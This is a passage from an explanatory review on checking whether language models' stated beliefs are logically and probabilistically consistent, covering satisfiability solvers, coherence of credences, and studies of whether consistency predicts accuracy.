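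A tester who finds one conflict may have many more to deal with. He et al. point out that the number of minimal conflict sets can grow exponentially with the size of the belief set. For example, ten people could stand in a circle, and for each person and the next, the model could name two more people, each younger than the first and older than the second. That makes only 40 claims, but a loop can pass through either of the two people at each of the ten steps, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ minimal conflict sets. Giving up two claims, one on each route at a single step, resolves them all.

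### Testing the whole set at once

A solver tests the whole set instead of relying on these partial checks, but it might not finish in a reasonable time. With 100 true/false variables, there are $2^{100}$ possible assignments, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A solver can quickly check whether one assignment works, but it may take a long time to find one that does.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Satisfiability for true/false variables is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and that a computer can efficiently translate every other problem in NP into it. No known method solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most experts believe that none exists. The problem is NP-complete even when each formula links only three variables. With only two variables per formula, as in "if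 $p$, then $q$", a computer can solve it in time proportional to its size.

NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and modern solvers do far better on most of the problems engineers give them. When a guess leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies which earlier choices caused it and adds a formula that rules out that combination. This often lets solvers handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. The claims about ages are even easier to check, because a computer can quickly search for loops among millions of people.

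How hard a formula is to solve depends on its ratio of conditions to variables as well as its size. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) shows this with random formulas of 75 variables, where each condition involves three variables. When there are few conditions, many solutions exist and the solver soon finds one, and when there are very many, it soon finds a contradiction. The hardest cases lie in between, at around 4.26 conditions per variable.

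Probabilistic coherence is also NP-complete, as Dragonevskiy notes, citing a proof from 1988. It is at least as hard as ordinary satisfiability because yes-or-no answers are a special case of credences. It is no harder than other NP-complete problems because a tester can prove coherence with a probability distribution over only a few worlds, even when the number of possible worlds is enormous. To match $n$ credences, the probabilities of the worlds must satisfy $n$ linear equations, plus one that makes them add up to 1. If such a system has a solution without negative numbers, it has one with at most $n+1$ positive numbers. A tester therefore never needs more than 101 worlds to prove that 100 credences are coherent.

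First-order logic, which can make claims about "all" and "some" members of an unlimited domain, raises a more fundamental problem. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every set of first-order sentences, whether the set is satisfiable. A systematic search for proofs will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but it may run forever if the set is satisfiable.

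Trying larger and larger worlds doesn't solve this problem. Suppose one stated belief is that everyone has someone older than them. Together with the two background assumptions about "older than", this requires infinitely many people, because any finite group includes someone with nobody older. The set is satisfiable, but a program that tries worlds with one person, then two, then three, and so on will never find one that works.

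Testers can avoid this by restricting the language. Salla and colleagues applied their policy rules only to the finite list of things in each case file, and they used a form of arithmetic for which solvers can always reach a verdict in principle. They also stopped the solver after 30 seconds and recorded "unknown" if it hadn't finished, so in practice the result can also depend on the time limit.

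### Can a language model judge satisfiability?

Language models may be unreliable at judging whether a set of ordinary sentences can all be true, though asking one would save the work of writing formulas and rules. Zhang and colleagues tested how well 12 models, up to GPT-5, could judge formulas. Most of the models classified nearly every formula as satisfiable, which gives high accuracy on a test where most formulas are satisfiable.

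To correct for this, the researchers took 70 unsatisfiable formulas of each size and made a satisfiable version of each with a small edit, such as negating one variable in one place. A model got credit only if it judged both versions correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" would score zero, and guessing at random would score 25 per cent. GPT-5 got 79 per cent of the pairs right with 25 variables. With 50 variables it got 35 per cent, and only about a fifth of its runs finished.

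The researchers also translated the formulas into an equivalent puzzle about choosing points in a network. With 25 variables, GPT-5's score fell from 79 per cent on the formulas to about 27 per cent on the network puzzle, so its verdict depended on how the problem was presented as well as on its logic. Newer models may well do better. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 solved nearly all of the laboratory puzzles by Zeevi and colleagues in their formal version, although those had only 12 variables.

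*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* reports that the large-scale conflicts models tend to miss include some that require counting. For example, the claims that four people each have one of three rooms and that no two share a room are consistent for any three of the people, but not for all four. A model that looks at only a few claims at a time won't notice the conflict.

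In one of the paper's tests, models had to find errors in proofs that were typically about 70 steps long. Each step depended on at most five earlier statements, so the task was a long series of small checks. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 96 per cent of the 300 proofs correctly, although always answering "correct" would have scored 82 per cent. It located the error in 88 per cent of the 53 faulty proofs, and GPT-5.2 did so in 64 per cent. DeepSeek-V3, an older model, reported errors in all 247 correct proofs. Models also often wrote faulty proof steps that they rejected when shown the same steps in isolation.

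Models can make the opposite mistake to the one Zhang and colleagues found. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) tested four models on sets of statements that refer to one another's truth in a circle. A simple example is "Statement 2 is true" and "Statement 1 is true or statement 2 is false". This set has exactly one solution, in which both statements are true, although it looks like a paradox. The models called satisfiable circular sets inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than matching sets without a circle. They answered 32 per cent of the circular cases correctly, compared with 72 per cent of the matching ones.

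A model's verdicts may contradict each other. It might classify three claims as contradictory but a larger set that includes all three as consistent, though the two verdicts can't both be right. He et al. warn that real models can make this kind of mistake and that their judgments can change with the prompt. The theoretical guarantees of their method assume that the model never makes such mistakes.

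Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, looked for signs of inconsistency inside a small model, Gemma 3 4B. The model labelled 85 statements about square circles, liar sentences and similar puzzles as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and was right about 55 per cent of them. A probe of its internal activity separated coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Lee declines to call this a concept of impossibility, partly because the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the information. The statements were also short, so the experiment didn't test whether a probe could detect a conflict spread across many separate answers.

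Given these results, it makes more sense for a language model to propose translations and possible conflicts than to give the final verdict. A solver can then test the formulas, and a person can compare any conflict set with the original answers.

### True but odd to assert

Satisfiability doesn't capture what is wrong with Moore's sentence, "It is raining, but I don't believe that". The usual explanation of Moore's paradox is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. The speaker therefore conveys a belief in the first half of the sentence and denies having it in the second.

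*Assertion and Belief* tested 12 models on 200 such sentences and, for comparison, on contradictions and ordinary sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but that's okay". Overall, the models judged the ordinary sentences most sensible and the contradictions least sensible, with Moore's sentences in between. People rank them in the same order.

The researchers then changed the situation so that a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Reading a sentence aloud doesn't imply believing it, so Robin's reply should no longer seem odd. The share of answers calling it sensible rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't. For the ordinary sentences, the share rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without.

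The models therefore seem to recognise that the problem lies in asserting the sentence, but they don't seem to work this out from the speaker's state of mind. The researchers asked them what a speaker with certain beliefs and evidence could say, and separately what beliefs and evidence a speaker might have after saying something. The two sets of answers didn't match. When the models reasoned, they often recalled a rule about the paradox instead. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of cases.

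A tester can make a solver reject Moore's sentence by adding the assumption that speakers believe whatever they affirm. Suppose a chatbot affirms that Paris is the capital of France and also says that it has no beliefs. Both claims can be true, but not if the chatbot believes everything it affirms. Whether to add that assumption depends on whether a model's answers express beliefs, which is disputed and can't be settled with a solver.

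### Can moral claims be true together?

Testing for joint satisfiability requires every claim to be true or false in each possible world. Philosophers disagree about whether moral claims meet this requirement. Moral realists think that "lying to patients is wrong" can be true in the same way as other claims. Expressivists think that it expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and doesn't describe a fact. On the simplest version of expressivism, no state of the world makes the claim true, so the test doesn't apply. Yet if a model outputs both "lying to patients is always wrong" and "lying to patients is sometimes fine", the two statements still seem to contradict each other.

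A tester can avoid the dispute by asking whether anyone could follow all of the model's moral advice. One way to check is to use deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, which treats an action as obligatory if people do it in every acceptable world and as permitted if they do it in at least one. "Lying is forbidden" and "lying is permitted" then conflict whether or not there are moral facts. But the standard version assumes that there is at least one acceptable world, which rules out conflicting obligations. Someone who has promised to be in two places at noon may have two obligations that can't both be met, in which case a solver using this logic would reject an accurate description of the situation.

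In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked each of three small models to adopt an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, which judges actions by their outcomes, and gave it three versions of the same moral problem. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, which adds operators such as "necessarily" and "obligatory" to ordinary logic. The researchers then compared the translated answers in pairs. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78 per cent, depending on the theory and the problem.

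These figures are hard to interpret. With three answers to each problem, there were only three pairs to compare per model, and checking pairs can miss a conflict among all three. The three versions of each problem also differed slightly in the moral tension they described, so different answers to them might both have been right. The researchers also list "mutually exclusive premises leading to identical states" among typical signs of inconsistency. But "if a lie would prevent harm, tell the truth" and "if a lie would not prevent harm, tell the truth" have mutually exclusive premises and the same conclusion, and anyone can follow both by never lying.

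## Whether consistency is evidence of truth

If the tester's translation is correct and the added rules are true, a verdict of "unsatisfiable" proves that the model has affirmed something false. Many people would also like to use consistency scores in place of answer keys, which are expensive to write and can't yet be written for forecasts about the 2030s. Mathematicians have proved part of what such a score can establish, but the rest depends on what kinds of mistakes language models make.

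### The least number of falsehoods

Many conflicts among a model's stated beliefs can prove that it has affirmed many falsehoods. If a tester must remove at least $r$ claims to make the set satisfiable, at least $r$ of the claims are false, because removing all the false claims always leaves a satisfiable set.

Finding $r$ exactly can take a long time in a large set, and a tester who estimates it instead needs to know whether the estimate could be too high or too low. Any successful repair gives up at least $r$ claims, so counting the claims it gives up can overstate the number proven false. Counting conflict sets that share no claims avoids this, because each set contains at least one false claim that isn't in the others. If there are seven such sets, at least seven claims are false.

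The number of false answers can be far higher than the minimum needed to explain the contradictions. Lin and colleagues estimated that removing all loops from GPT-4o's comparisons of 20 items by time would mean discarding 8 of the 190 answers. If 8 is the true minimum, at least 8 answers were wrong. But a model that reversed the whole timeline would get all 190 answers wrong without creating a loop.

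### Improving credences without new information

Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain tomorrow. If it rains, the errors are 0.4 and 0.6, and their squares add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. The total is the same if it stays dry. Changing both credences to 0.5 lowers the total to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. Anyone can therefore make these forecasts more accurate without knowing anything about the weather.

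Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that score better in every possible world, and that no such improvement exists for credences that are already coherent. De Finetti had begun this work using squared errors, as in the Brier score. Predd and colleagues covered all continuous scoring rules that are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by announcing what they believe. With squared errors, someone who believes that rain has a probability of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 0.6 and 0.2425 for saying 0.65. If the penalty were the plain size of the error, they would expect 0.48 for saying 0.6 and 0.47 for saying 0.65, so that rule isn't proper. It also gives no reason to correct incoherent forecasts of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no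 rain, because their total error is 1 whether or not it rains, the same as for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5.

A drawing shows why the result holds for squared errors. Plot the credence in rain along one side of a square and the credence in no rain along the other. The two possible worlds are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent credences are the points on the straight line between them. Stepping from (0.6, 0.6) directly to the nearest point on that line, (0.5, 0.5), brings us closer to both corners. With more claims, the coherent credences fill a solid shape whose corners are the possible worlds, and a step to the nearest point of the shape brings us closer to every corner. If $c$ is the original list of credences, $c^*$ the nearest coherent list, and $w$ the list of ones and zeros for any possible world, then

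$$\|c - w\|^2 \;\ge\; \|c - c^*\|^2 + \|c^* - w\|^2.$$

In the example, this is 0.52 = 0.02 + 0.50. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) explains that other scoring rules have their own measures of distance. The nearest coherent credences can therefore depend on the rule.

The guaranteed improvement is often tiny because it equals the square of a distance that may be small. In the stock forecasts, GPT-OSS-120B had an average Dutch-book score of 0.0021. Moving each forecast by at most 0.0021 can make a set of forecasts with that score coherent, so the guaranteed improvement in the Brier score is at most $0.0021^2$, or about 0.000004, while the models' Brier scores were around 0.2. For Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.04, which would be a large improvement.

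The guarantee also covers only the total over all the claims. If it rains, lowering the credence in rain from 0.6 to 0.5 makes that forecast worse, and the gain comes from the forecast of no rain.

Making a model's credences coherent can reduce their squared error but make more of its yes-or-no verdicts wrong. Suppose a model's credence in a true claim is 0.55 in one wording and 0.35 in another. Averaging them gives 0.45 for both. This lowers the summed squared error from 0.625 to 0.605, but a tester who counts credences above 0.5 as "yes" now finds two wrong verdicts instead of one. Dragonevskiy made a small model's credences coherent in this way, without training. The share of correct verdicts rose from 52.7 to 61.2 per cent on claims and their negations, but fell from 50.0 to 46.8 per cent on paraphrases.

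A solver's repairs can also make a set of beliefs less accurate. In the MaxSAT example, the solver rejected "Cal is older than Ann". If Cal is the oldest and Ben the youngest, that claim was true, and the repair cut the number of correct verdicts from two out of three to one. BeliefBank's repairs raised accuracy a great deal, but they used rules from outside the model.

### Coherent falsehoods

Philosophers have debated whether coherence is evidence of truth mainly in connection with coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with the believer's other beliefs. Coherentists usually require beliefs to support and explain one another, as the parts of a good detective's theory do, and not just to be capable of all being true together.

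An old objection is that many coherent systems are false. The comparisons of 20 items show how many there can be. If no two items share a date, there are $2^{190}$ ways to answer the 190 questions, or about $1.6 \times 10^{57}$. Only $20!$ of these, about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, contain no loops. Consistency therefore rules out nearly every possible set of answers, but only one of the remaining sets is entirely correct.

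Peter Klein and Ted Warfield raised a different objection in 1994, that adding a belief can make a set more coherent but less likely to be entirely true. In their example, a detective has good evidence that Dunnit committed a murder, including several witnesses who say they saw him do it. But another credible witness says she saw Dunnit 200 miles away at the time. Then the detective learns that Dunnit has an identical twin, and that the last witness saw the twin. The detective's beliefs now fit together much better, yet the larger set is less likely to be entirely true because it contains all the original beliefs and one more that might be wrong. If the original beliefs had a 40 per cent chance of all being true, and the claim about the twin is 90 per cent likely given that they are, the larger set has a 36 per cent chance of being entirely true.

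Coherentists can reply that this compares sets of different sizes. Adding any uncertain claim to a set lowers the chance that everything in it is true, even if the added claim is backed by excellent evidence. The detective cares whether Dunnit is guilty, and learning about the twin makes Dunnit's guilt more likely.

The reply is convincing for a single conclusion, but the objection matters when someone wants to trust a whole set of beliefs. A large set, like the book of 300 statements in the preface example, can be very likely to contain a mistake even though each belief in it is probably true and fits well with the rest.

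### When agreement is evidence

The philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the standard defence of coherence in 1946. If several unreliable witnesses tell the same story without having talked to each other, the best explanation is usually that the story is true. Suppose two people each say in which of ten years Ann was born, and each has a 40 per cent chance of being right. They name the same year. How likely that year is to be correct depends on how they make mistakes:

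| How the two people make mistakes | Chance that the agreed year is correct |
|---|---|
| Independently, with errors spread evenly over the other nine years | 80% |
| The second copies the first | 40% |
| Independently, but both name the same wrong year whenever they are wrong | 31% |

In the first case, the probability that both are right is 0.16, and the probability that both name the same wrong year is 0.04. In the last case, the probability that both name the same wrong year is 0.36. When a misconception is popular, agreement can therefore be evidence against an answer, even between people who have never met.

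Answers from one language model are rarely independent, because the same network produces them all from the same training text. Asking a question repeatedly shows how much the answer varies by chance, but a false belief will keep coming up. Asking different questions is a better test. If a model is wrong about the distance from Hamburg to Munich, its other distances need not be wrong in a way that fits. This test fails when the model works out several answers from one false belief. A model that dates Ann's birth ten years too early, and calculates well, will give consistent but wrong ages for her at her wedding, her first job and her retirement.

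Agreement from a second model may not be independent evidence either. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) cites several studies in which leading models made highly correlated mistakes. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether consistency predicts accuracy in practice.

### Better forecasters contradict themselves less

The best evidence for a link between consistency and truth comes from forecasting. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested eight models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, with various prompting methods. They took 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles, all of which had answers by late August 2024. From these, they built groups of related questions and asked the models each question separately.

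They checked ten rules. One is that the probability of two events both happening must equal the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. If a model gives a party a 50 per cent chance of winning an election, and an 80 per cent chance of cutting taxes if it wins, it should give a 40 per cent chance that the party does both.

To measure violations, the researchers calculated how much a trader could be sure of earning from a market maker who starts with the model's probabilities and adjusts prices on a logarithmic scale. For a claim with credence $p$ and its negation with credence $q$, the profit is

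$$V = -2\log\!\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right).$$

The logarithmic measure gives about 0.01 for credences of 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.057 for credences of 0.89 and 0.01. The Dutch-book score from the stock study would be 0.05 for both pairs, since each sum is 0.1 away from 1. The logarithmic measure is stricter about probabilities near 0 or 1, where a small difference can separate a rare event from an almost impossible one.

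More consistent forecasters had better Brier scores on both sets of questions. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, including the one about conditional probabilities, but consistency on other rules had little connection with accuracy. The researchers left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 0.5, because including them would have made the link look stronger. Andrews and Sarkar found a similar link for stock forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

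A likely explanation is that more capable models are better at many things, including forecasting and arithmetic with probabilities, so making a forecaster more consistent wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program that generates questions related to the original one and adjusts the model's answers until they are consistent. The adjusted answers broke fewer of the rules the program used, but the improvement didn't extend to other rules, and the forecasts didn't become more accurate.

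This is compatible with the theorem about nearest coherent credences. The theorem guarantees a better total score across the original question and all the added ones, whereas the experiment tested accuracy against the outcomes of the original questions. An adjustment can improve the total while making the answer to the original question worse, as in the rain example.

### Answers that survive an irrelevant remark

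In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested individual answers by putting an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before each question, such as "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They sampled 30 answers to the plain question and 30 to versions with added sentences, and gave the model a score near 1 if the two groups were alike. The score measures stability rather than joint satisfiability, but they use it for the same purpose, as a sign of correctness that requires no answer key.

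The study's main comparison covered 16 models and six benchmarks. Its measure of success was the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher stability score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Benchmark | Stability with added remarks | Agreement when repeating the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.861 |
| FActScore (facts in longer texts) | 0.873 | 0.858 |
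| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 |
| High school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 |

The rank correlation between stability and correctness was 0.624 on FActScore and 0.642 on SimpleQA. Added remarks worked better than repetition on every benchmark, probably because repetition does little to make a model change a wrong answer. The method also worked better for larger models in the two model families compared by size.

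The weak result for statistics shows that the method fails when models keep giving the same wrong answer. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions that models answered wrongly but very stably, like the two people who always name the same wrong year. Wu and colleagues attribute these errors to shared misconceptions. The study of neighbouring questions would catch some of them, but only because it checks the neighbours against known answers.

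### Asking about each option separately

Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, tested 11 small open models that answer questions about pictures. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then asked about each option separately. A consistent model should say yes to the option it chose and no to all the others. For option $k$, the score combines its probability in the multiple-choice question, $m_k$, with the probabilities of "yes" to each option on its own, $y_1, \dots, y_K$:

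$$s_k = \sqrt{m_k \sqrt{y_k \cdot \min_{i \ne k} (1 - y_i)}}.$$

The model's score on the question is the largest $s_k$. Suppose it chooses the first option with probability 0.8 and, when asked about each of the four options separately, says yes with probabilities 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Its score is then about 0.77. The second option lowers the score because the model says yes to it with probability 0.4.

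Across six sets of questions, the correlation between a model's average consistency score and its ordinary accuracy ranged from 0.54 to 0.92. The paper emphasises higher correlations, from 0.84 to 0.97, with a measure that also requires the right answer to every yes-or-no question. Part of that stronger correlation is built in, because the consistency score uses the same yes-or-no answers.

A correlation of 0.55 is low enough that ranking models by consistency can be misleading. On one benchmark, ConBench, Gemma 3 12B came first for consistency but seventh for accuracy, while the most accurate model, Qwen3-VL 8B, came fifth for consistency. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a biased model can give consistent answers that are wrong.

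### Learning from consistent errors

Models could acquire consistent falsehoods from their training text. Training might filter them out, because true statements fit together and errors usually don't. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The errors were random in one version of the text, while in the other they all came from one false rule per problem type.

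To measure a model's preference, Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of every error that his generator could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}.$$

A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50 per cent. Many earlier experiments compared the correct answer with a single wrong one, which is misleading when errors vary. A model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.05 to each of ten wrong ones is as likely to be wrong as right, but the correct answer is ten times as probable as any wrong answer it is compared with.

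| Model size (parameters) | Share for the correct solution, random errors | Share for the correct solution, one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models gave correct solutions a higher probability than random errors, but not a higher probability than solutions that followed a consistent false rule. The figures just below 50 per cent don't show a preference for falsehood, because the false solutions were slightly shorter, which makes them more probable. For solutions of equal length, the figure was 49.3 per cent. The smallest models' figures are probably very low because these models assign some probability to errors that were not in their training data.

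Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, gave a similar result. They ranked the correct solution higher in 54 to 57 per cent of pairs when the errors were random, and in about 50 per cent when the errors followed a false rule. When the false rule appeared more often than the truth, the models favoured it. With 60 per cent false solutions, a model ranked the false one higher in 72 per cent of pairs. With 80 per cent, the figure was 90 per cent.

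This is a preprint by a single author about models far smaller than today's chatbots, and he has withdrawn several claims from its first version, including his explanation of why the preference arises. He also can't explain one exception, a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem. The models still favoured the correct solution in that case, with a share of 55.6 per cent. Still, the main contrast fits the example of the two witnesses, because truth has an advantage when errors differ from one another, and that advantage can disappear when they agree.

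Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia articles so that, for instance, "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text showed no bias toward the original. The altered text is almost as consistent as the original, so a model that learns only from text has little evidence of which is true.

### Models that approve their own mistakes

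Mancoridis and Hitzig tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for self-consistency. In one test, a model changed a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then answered the new question. In others, it gave an example of a concept and later judged whether the example was valid. The researchers adjusted the scores so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant perfect consistency.

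They then compared these scores with how often the models repeated medical mistakes from a catalogue that physicians had reviewed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy on medical exam questions. In their statistical model, a self-consistency score that is 0.2 higher goes with about 25 per cent higher odds of repeating a mistake.

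The study appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, but its result is fragile. The link was barely statistically significant across only ten models ($p = 0.036$). Within a single model, self-consistency on a medical concept didn't predict mistakes about that concept. The link also weakened considerably without one test, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then evaluates it. A model that readily approves incomplete reasoning may also approve medical advice that lacks a safety warning, which is one kind of mistake in the catalogue.

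Differences between the tests help reconcile the opposite results for forecasters and doctors' assistants. A forecaster passes if its probabilities obey the rules of arithmetic. In most of the self-evaluation tests, a model passes by approving its own work, so a general tendency to say yes could raise its score. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't fully separated that tendency from real consistency.

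### Training a model to be coherent

If coherent models are usually more accurate, developers might try to improve accuracy by training for coherence. Dragonevskiy did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. He trained some copies on facts alone. For the others, he added a penalty equal to the profit that a bettor could guarantee from their answers to a claim and its negation, or to one claim in two formats. In a second experiment, he weakened this penalty and also penalised the squared error on every claim in the bets whose truth he knew. The averages were:

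| Training | Incoherence on negations | Correct on new facts | Correct on chains of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, facts only | 0.331 | 86.2% | 95.0% |
| First experiment, with coherence penalty | 0.003 | 78.9% | 70.4% |
| Second experiment, facts only | 0.282 | 83.2% | 94.0% |
| Second experiment, with coherence and accuracy penalties | 0.0015 | 84.8% | 91.4% |

In the first experiment, the penalty made the model coherent but less accurate. Two of the four runs went wrong. Dragonevskiy found that a model could fail by giving every claim a credence of 0.5, or by giving extreme credences that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth. The second experiment added a penalty that mostly prevented these failures, but it required known answers. When he repeated the method on a model with 7 billion parameters, one of four runs ended with only 51.3 per cent of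 new facts correct.

Dragonevskiy also measured existing models without training them. The median incoherence was 0.0001 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.024 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The larger model was almost completely certain of most of its answers, whether or not it had any way of knowing them. Since certainty about a consistent fiction also gets an incoherence score of 0, he concludes that some of the apparent improvement is just greater confidence.

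The median also hid serious conflicts on some topics. Qwen2.5-7B's median incoherence was 0.43 on the heights of mountains and 0.48 on the lengths of rivers, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a pair of claims. This is again a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and most of the evidence comes from one family of small models. A model from another family, SmolLM3-3B, was more confident about real facts than about invented ones.

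### Looking for truth inside a model

Collin Burns and three colleagues had faced the problem of empty coherence in 2022, when they tried to find out what a model represents as true without using any labelled examples. They trained a probe on pairs of statements that can't both be true, such as a question with the answer "yes" and the same question with the answer "no". If the probe gives the two statements $p^+$ and $p^-$, its penalty is

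$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term makes the two numbers add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. The idea was that few things inside a model other than truth should have this pattern. The method worked surprisingly well. Across six models and ten sets of questions, it was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

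In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can satisfy the same conditions by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a bird. The probe could give 1 to the answer "yes" and 0 to "no" when the question mentions a bird, and do the reverse when it doesn't. Its penalty would be 0, although its outputs wouldn't depend on which answer is true. In experiments, when the researchers added either "banana" or "shed" to each text at random, the probes often sorted the texts by that word.

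Later researchers have given consistency a smaller role in the search for beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein made it one of four standards, and Dies and colleagues used correct labels to train their probes before measuring coherence.

### Proving error, ranking models and certifying answers

The evidence a tester needs depends on what the consistency score is for. Proving that a model makes errors requires the least, because the tester doesn't need to know whether the model's answers are independent or how its mistakes arise. A newspaper could show that a chatbot is unreliable with three incompatible answers and no answer key.

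Ranking models by a consistency score requires evidence that the particular score goes with accuracy on similar questions. The ten rules that Paleka and colleagues tested differed greatly in how closely they tracked accuracy, and in the medical study higher consistency went with lower accuracy. A tester could first try the score on older questions with known answers, then use it to compare models on new ones. The score may stop predicting accuracy once developers train their models to do well on it. In Dragonevskiy's first experiment, models trained with the penalty were more coherent but less accurate than those trained without it.

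Certifying a particular answer is harder still, because the chance that a consistent answer is correct also depends on how often the model is right overall. Suppose a model passes a consistency test on 90 per cent of the questions it gets right and 20 per cent of those it gets wrong. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, about 95 per cent of the answers that pass are correct. If it is right only 15 per cent of the time, about 44 per cent of the answers that pass are correct.

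Wu and colleagues found the same effect. Averaged over different cut-offs for the stability score, roughly 94 per cent of the answers above the cut-off were correct on the arithmetic benchmark, but only about 39 per cent were correct on SimpleQA, where most models do badly. Gu and colleagues found that for models with an average consistency score above 0.3, usually more than 80 per cent of the answers that passed a strict version of their test were correct. That might be accurate enough for captioning photographs, but not for choosing a dose of medicine. To find the figure for a new subject, someone has to check whether a sample of the passing answers is correct.
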